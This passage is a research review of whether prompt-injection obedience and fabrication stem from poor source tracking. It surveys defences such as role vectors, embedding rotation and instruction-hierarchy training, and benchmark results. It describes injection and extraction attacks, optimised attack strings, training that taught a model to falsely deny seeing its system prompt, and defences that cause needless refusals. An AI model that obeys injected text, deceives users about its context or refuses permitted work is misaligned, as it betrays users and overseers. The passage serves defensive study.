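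Variation between prompts is easier to deal with. In Dasu and colleagues' study of code, the prompt explained 34% of the variance in outcomes and the model explained 15%. Of the 270 prompts, 33 fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. A score from ten prompts would be unreliable, because about a quarter of the variance between models' averages would be noise even if every model answered the same ten. With 270 shared prompts, noise would fall to about 1%, if the variance not explained by prompt or model is random.

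Artificial Analysis found similar stability in a different kind of test, AA-Omniscience, where net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across 86 models. Large tests can therefore rank models consistently on questions of the same kind. Their scores may not carry over to other kinds of questions, though, and the differences between models may be too small to be useful. On F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security index that combines injections and jailbreaks, six models from GPT-5.4 to Claude Sonnet 5.5 score between 91.8 and 93.2, close enough that small errors can change their order.

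### A comparison of recent models

Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of the differences between families. The table sets out four such steps, using system cards and independent tests from 2026:

| Earlier and later model | Fabrication | Response to planted or untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 12.2% → 4.2% at launch, later revised to 9.4% → 2% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
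| Claude Opus 4.8 → Fable 5 | 36% → 48% | 5.5% → best result recorded by June |
| Claude Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | 48% → about 69% | Anthropic's best result by September |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 → Sonnet 5 | Marked improvement | Slightly worse on prefills and harmful system prompts |

The fabrication figures for the GPT models come from OpenAI's benchmark of false claims about a model's capabilities. OpenAI also tested factual accuracy on conversations where users had reported errors, and found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. The injection figures are the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, based on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests. Astra's result is for a version with safeguards on.

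The fabrication figures for the Claude models in the second and third rows are hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. The rates for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come second-hand from a forum discussion between bastawhiz and solid_fuel, and the rate for Fable 5.1 is the estimate worked out above. That estimate uses a newer version of the test, from which Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models could answer. This should have little effect on a rate that leaves out correct answers, but the comparison is still approximate.

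Anthropic ran the injection tests on Mythos, not Fable. The two are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. The 5.5% for Opus 4.8 is also a success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The attacks may not have been the same as those used on the GPT models, so the table supports comparisons within a row but not between the two developers.

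The table leaves out the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, because they lack comparable figures on both failures. The four steps are also too few, and their measures too different, for a meaningful correlation.

### What it means when the failures part

Both failures became less common between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but this is weak evidence that they share a cause, because nearly every score improved at once. Astra was also better at medical questions, more resistant to jailbreaks and less likely to take destructive actions. In addition, OpenAI had trained it specifically against injection attacks.

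The Claude models are more informative because their rates of the two failures moved in opposite directions. From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, and again from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the models apparently became more likely to guess when they did not know an answer, while their resistance to injection improved. This is evidence against the strong claim that source tracking alone determines both failure rates. It also means developers cannot treat a low rate of successful injections as a sign that a model rarely makes things up.

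This split does not rule out a shared contribution. Fabrication may depend on source tracking and a model's willingness to guess, while obedience to injected commands may depend on source tracking and training against attacks. A new model could then track sources better and still fabricate more if it had also become more willing to guess. The Claude figures also cover only closed-book questions. A split between injection and context-induced fabrication would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

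Sonnet 5 comes closer to showing the opposite pattern. Anthropic reports that it hallucinated much less than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to prefills. A model may continue from a prefill because it mistakes the text for its own, which is a source error, but it can also do so while recognising the text as foreign. Sonnet 5 also regressed on harmful system prompts, but those instructions come from a source that normally has authority. Neither result shows that Sonnet 5 became easier to hijack through a web page.

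Chang and colleagues' models would allow a better-controlled test, because those trained on the same data share their family, size and nearly all of their training. Researchers could measure context-induced fabrication and obedience to planted commands in each model, then check whether, among models trained on the same data, those that did worse on one measure also did worse on the other. With 75 pretraining runs, they could distinguish a correlation of about 0.3 from zero. Differences in capability and release date would be unlikely to explain a link, but models of 1 billion parameters may be too poor at using tools for the result to apply to commercial agents.

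## Whether marking the source reduces both failures

Researchers can test the effect of source tracking by training two copies of one model on the same data and marking where each token came from more clearly in only one copy. Comparing successive commercial models can't isolate this effect because they differ in too many other ways. If poor source tracking causes both failures, the copy with clearer marking should follow fewer injected commands and accept fewer false statements from untrusted text. Several groups have measured the effect on commands, but their main results don't cover invented facts.

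### A role vector for every token

A role tag marks only the edges of a passage, so the model has to carry the information forward to every token inside it. In *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), Wu and colleagues attach the role to each token instead. A model begins by looking up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for that token. The software that assembles the context knows which channel the token came through, so it can add a second vector for that channel:

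input = embedding(token) + vector(role)

The model learns the role vectors during fine-tuning, along with its other parameters. An attacker who controls the words on a web page can't choose their vector, because the software assigns it. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy under attack rose by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another.

This signal enters only at the bottom of the model and may fade as later layers transform it. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore add a role vector to the activations *h* at every layer:

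new *h*(token, layer) = *h*(token, layer) + *s*(role, layer)

Each layer learns its own vectors *s*. In Llama-3.1-8B, with three roles, this adds about 400,000 numbers, or 0.005% of the model's parameters.

Kariyappa and Suh compared this method with special tokens alone and with a role vector at the input only. They trained every version on the same examples of attacks. Some versions learned by imitating good responses (supervised training), and others by learning to prefer a good response to a bad one (preference training). Handwritten attacks hardly ever succeeded against any of them, so these attacks could not show which signal was best. The researchers then used a much stronger attack, which searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes the model print "hacked!" and needs access to the model's internals. The table gives its success rate:

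| Model and training | No defence | Special tokens | Vector at input | Vector in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 77.5% | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference | 77.5% | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised | 99.5% | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, preference | 99.5% | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 99.5% | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
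| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 99.5% | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

Repeating the vector in every layer helped in all six cases. Training was the same within each row, so the differences between the last three columns come from the signal. Ordinary performance fell only slightly, with the largest loss, 4.2%, in Llama-3.1-8B after supervised training. But every attack had the same harmless goal and took place in a single exchange, so the tests were far from an agent's normal work.

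### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a fixed rotation instead of a learned vector. They leave the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged. For a data token, they split the embedding into pairs of numbers and turn each pair by 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

The rotated pair has the same length as the original, and is perpendicular to it because *a* × (−*b*) + *b* × *a* = 0. The word "send" in a user's request and the same word in an email therefore enter the model as perpendicular vectors. The method adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means.

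Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on ordinary instructions that contained no attacks, which makes the experiment a useful test of source tracking because the models had no attacks to memorise. Their separation score is the share of instructions a model ignored in the data part of a prompt, out of those it carried out in the instruction part. Rotation raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with models that had special tokens and a prompt explaining which text was data, and ordinary performance changed little.

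The effect on injection varied more. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of text tasks and from 15.3% to 8.8% on its counterpart for code. On the out-of-distribution version of another benchmark, StruQ, it fell from 45% to 36%. Almost all of that last drop came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, while the average for the other four models fell only from 50.2% to 49.4%. Marking the source clearly is evidently not enough if ordinary training gives the model little reason to use the mark.

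The learned role vector shows the same problem. It brought little or no average improvement in Zverev and colleagues' experiments, although Wu and colleagues had reported substantial gains. Training could explain the difference, since Zverev and colleagues left out the attack examples that such defences normally use. The vector's effect also seems to fade as the input passes through the model. Linear probes separated instructions from data perfectly at the input with either the vector or the rotation, but in later layers the vector did no better than special tokens, while the rotation kept its advantage.

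Zverev and colleagues also came close to changing a source's weight directly. In 1,000 prompts with an injected instruction in the data, they gave the injected tokens the unrotated embeddings that mark instructions. The words stayed the same, but the model carried out the injected instruction almost twice as often. The source signal therefore affects how often these models follow an instruction. Researchers could make the same swap on a false statement and test whether the model treats it as true more often.

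None of these signals guarantees security. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible when instructions and data share embeddings and the architecture does not enforce their separation. The proof does not establish how far a better signal can lower the rate of successful attacks.

### Leaving the untrusted text out

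A model can resist an injected command by treating it as information or by ignoring the text. Attack success rate, the usual measure, is the same in both cases. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,168 examples that distinguishes them. In one example, the model has to list every university mentioned in a document that contains the injected question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that answers "California" has followed the injected question, one that includes Stanford in the list has processed the question as data, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it.

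They tested 48 configurations of models and defences, and none scored high on both security and faithfulness to the data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Defence | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| Learned role vector at input | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| Rotation | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

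The rows don't add up to 100% because a model can both obey the text and process it, or produce something that fits none of the categories. The defence SecAlign marks the data with special tokens and uses preference training. Another defence, DefensiveTokens, was nearly as secure but ignored the text twice as often.

Such omissions would distort any test of fabrication. If a defended model accepts fewer false statements from a web page, it may be better at judging the source, or it may be ignoring the page. If it is ignoring the page, it would also miss true statements and might fill the gap from memory. A source mark could then reduce injection while causing new fabrications. Hermon and colleagues' benchmark can't detect these fabrications, because it would still count a list as correct if it contained all the right universities and an invented one.

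More training can reduce the omissions without making the model obey more of the inserted text. Hermon and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter SecAlign model to prefer processing inserted text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On document editing, which this training did not include, the share of insertions the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, while the share it obeyed stayed around 1%.

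### Training models to rank instructions

A model can see from a clear mark where text came from, but it must also learn what each source is allowed to do. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) set out the ranking of roles that OpenAI carried over to its later models. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In the first kind, the instructions agreed. The researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to respond as it would have to the whole request.

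In the second kind, a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one. For web pages, Wallace and colleagues trained another model to write commands that misled the first, and inserted these commands into search results. They then trained the first model to answer as if the commands were absent. Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused harmless requests more often.

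This training can work against truthfulness. To protect system prompts, Wallace and colleagues taught the model to act as if it could not see them. In one of their examples, a user asks what the first message of the chat contained, and the model is supposed to reply that the user's question is the first message. The reply is false, and the model has to detect the system prompt to conceal it. Although this is only one example, it shows that training a model to obey a ranking of sources does not necessarily make it more honest about them.

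Later work has varied both the marks and the training. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds a second learned vector for each role. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines special tokens, role vectors and preference training to teach models more than four levels of authority. *Beyond Oracle* pairs conflicting instructions with small programs that check which one the model followed.

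OpenAI applied a similar method to a commercial model, GPT-5-Mini. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained it by reinforcement learning on simple tasks that a program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret, while an attacking model kept revising its attempts to make GPT-5-Mini fail. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the score on an internal set of fixed injection attacks rose from 0.44 to 1.00. People who could refine their attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% after. Scores on science and mathematics questions held steady, though users' preference for the model's responses fell slightly.

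Part of such an improvement can come from the model becoming less willing to follow anyone's instructions. When Guo and colleagues left out the examples that penalise needless refusals, average robustness was even higher, at 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness on safety tests from 77.3% to 61.3%.

### Learning the role or learning the attack

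Ye and colleagues distinguish between a model that resists a command because it perceives the command's true role and one that resists because it recognises a familiar attack. Only the first kind of resistance should carry over to attacks with new wording. The distinction also matters for the common cause of the two failures, because learning to recognise attacks does not teach a model to question a false date.

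In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 had learned to tell roles apart after fine-tuning on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' method. The system prompt limited what the model could do, and a further sentence, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, told it to ignore those limits. That sentence had authority only in the system prompt. The original model refused 100% of requests when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the system prompt. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2%. Fine-tuning had almost removed the model's sensitivity to the role, but a standard test with attacks only in the user's message would have shown excellent security.

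The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless examples so that it could not memorise attacks, but it learned other shortcuts. Its responses barely changed when they swapped the contents of the system and user roles, which suggests that it recognised instructions by the type of task. It also gave extra weight to whatever came first. Placing a few general sentences before the main instruction cut the model's success rate against one attack from 100% to below 50%.

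Adding swapped examples to the training data removed much of the first problem. The defence's success rate against one set of attempts to extract the system prompt rose from 33% to 96%. Wang and colleagues argue that patching shortcuts one by one could go on indefinitely, and they propose a stronger mark instead. Models receive a position number for each token, and the researchers add a fixed gap to the numbers of all user tokens. This preserves the order within each role but makes the boundary between roles much easier to detect. They report substantial improvements.

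Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found that models trained with SecAlign or StruQ, the earlier defence that the benchmark is named after, had learned shortcuts. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama 3 with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without a defence, it refused the second only 4% of the time. With SecAlign, Llama 3 refused the second question 34% of the time and Mistral about 90%. Injected commands usually come late in the training examples, so the models seem to have learned to treat late instructions as attacks.

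Words common in attacks had a smaller effect. The fine-tuned models refused harmless prompts containing these words at most 12 percentage points more often than the undefended models did. The increases of 40 to 49 points that Li and colleagues emphasise occurred in two external filters that screen text before the model reads it. Both fine-tuning defences train models to ignore commands in data but don't teach a full ranking of roles, so these results don't show that GPT-5-Mini learned the same shortcuts.

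### Starting from fabrication

Researchers can also test the reverse by training a model to fabricate less and checking whether it obeys fewer injected commands. Rewarding "I don't know" changes how confident a model must be before it answers, but doesn't teach it to tell who wrote the text in its context. If a model trained this way also resisted injections better, general caution would be the likelier explanation, as in the version of GPT-5-Mini that refused too much.

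Training a model to cite its sources is a more direct test, because the model has to connect each statement with a passage. But this training could make prompt injection worse, because a model rewarded for relying on retrieved pages may give all their text more weight, including any commands. The model could also correctly cite a page as the source of a command and still carry out the command.

Li, Chu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on claims from users and documents but did not test them on injected commands. Running an injection benchmark on those models before and after the fine-tuning would give a first result without new training, though an improvement could still come from the models becoming less ready to accept anything.

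### A test of both failures in one model

A full cross-test could start from one open-weight model, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers would fine-tune one copy with a role vector in every layer and another on the same data with ordinary role tags. A third copy would have ordinary tags and extra training to comply less with everyone, until it followed instructions in web pages as rarely as the first. If the third copy also accepted as few false statements as the first, lower compliance would be enough to explain the result. Each version would need several training runs, because Chang and colleagues found that even the order of the training examples affects a model's vulnerability.

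The training should at first cover only commands. If the model then also gives less weight to false statements from web pages, what it learned about the source's authority has carried over to reliability. If not, the researchers should repeat the experiment with training examples of both commands and false statements. If the model handles false statements better only after this second experiment, that would suggest it can use the same mark for both purposes but has to learn each use separately.

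The injected commands should use wording that did not appear in training, and they should be written by people or programs that can adapt to the model. Each command should also appear in the user's message, where the model ought to obey it. False statements should be paired in the same way, and the same web pages should also contain true statements, to catch a model that has started ignoring the pages. To measure snowballing, researchers could put a false date in the model's own earlier answer. The test should also include closed-book questions, with separate scores for right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

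The main measure would be how much more the mark changes the influence of the web page than the influence of the user:

source effect = change in log odds for the page − change in log odds for the user

In a made-up example, the mark lowers the rate at which the model obeys instructions from web pages from 30% to 5%, and from users from 95% to 94%. The log-odds change by −2.10 for web pages and −0.19 for users, so the source effect is about −1.9, and nearly all of the change is specific to web pages. Acceptance of false statements falls from 60% to 50% for web pages and from 70% to 61% for users. Here the source effect is almost zero, even though the model accepts fewer false statements from web pages, because it has become harder to persuade in general.

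The explanations predict different patterns after training on commands alone:

| Explanation | Injected commands | False statements on web pages | Closed-book fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source signal governs both authority and reliability | Fewer obeyed | Fewer accepted | Unchanged |
| The model learns authority and reliability separately | Fewer obeyed | Unchanged until training includes facts | Unchanged |
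| The model has become less compliant | Fewer obeyed, from users too | Fewer accepted, from users too | Fewer wrong answers, more refusals |
| The model has memorised attacks | Fewer obeyed in familiar wording only | Unchanged | Unchanged |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 34% in the share of false statements accepted, the test would need about 1,000 questions for each model. Measuring the source effect would take roughly twice as many, because it combines four rates instead of two.
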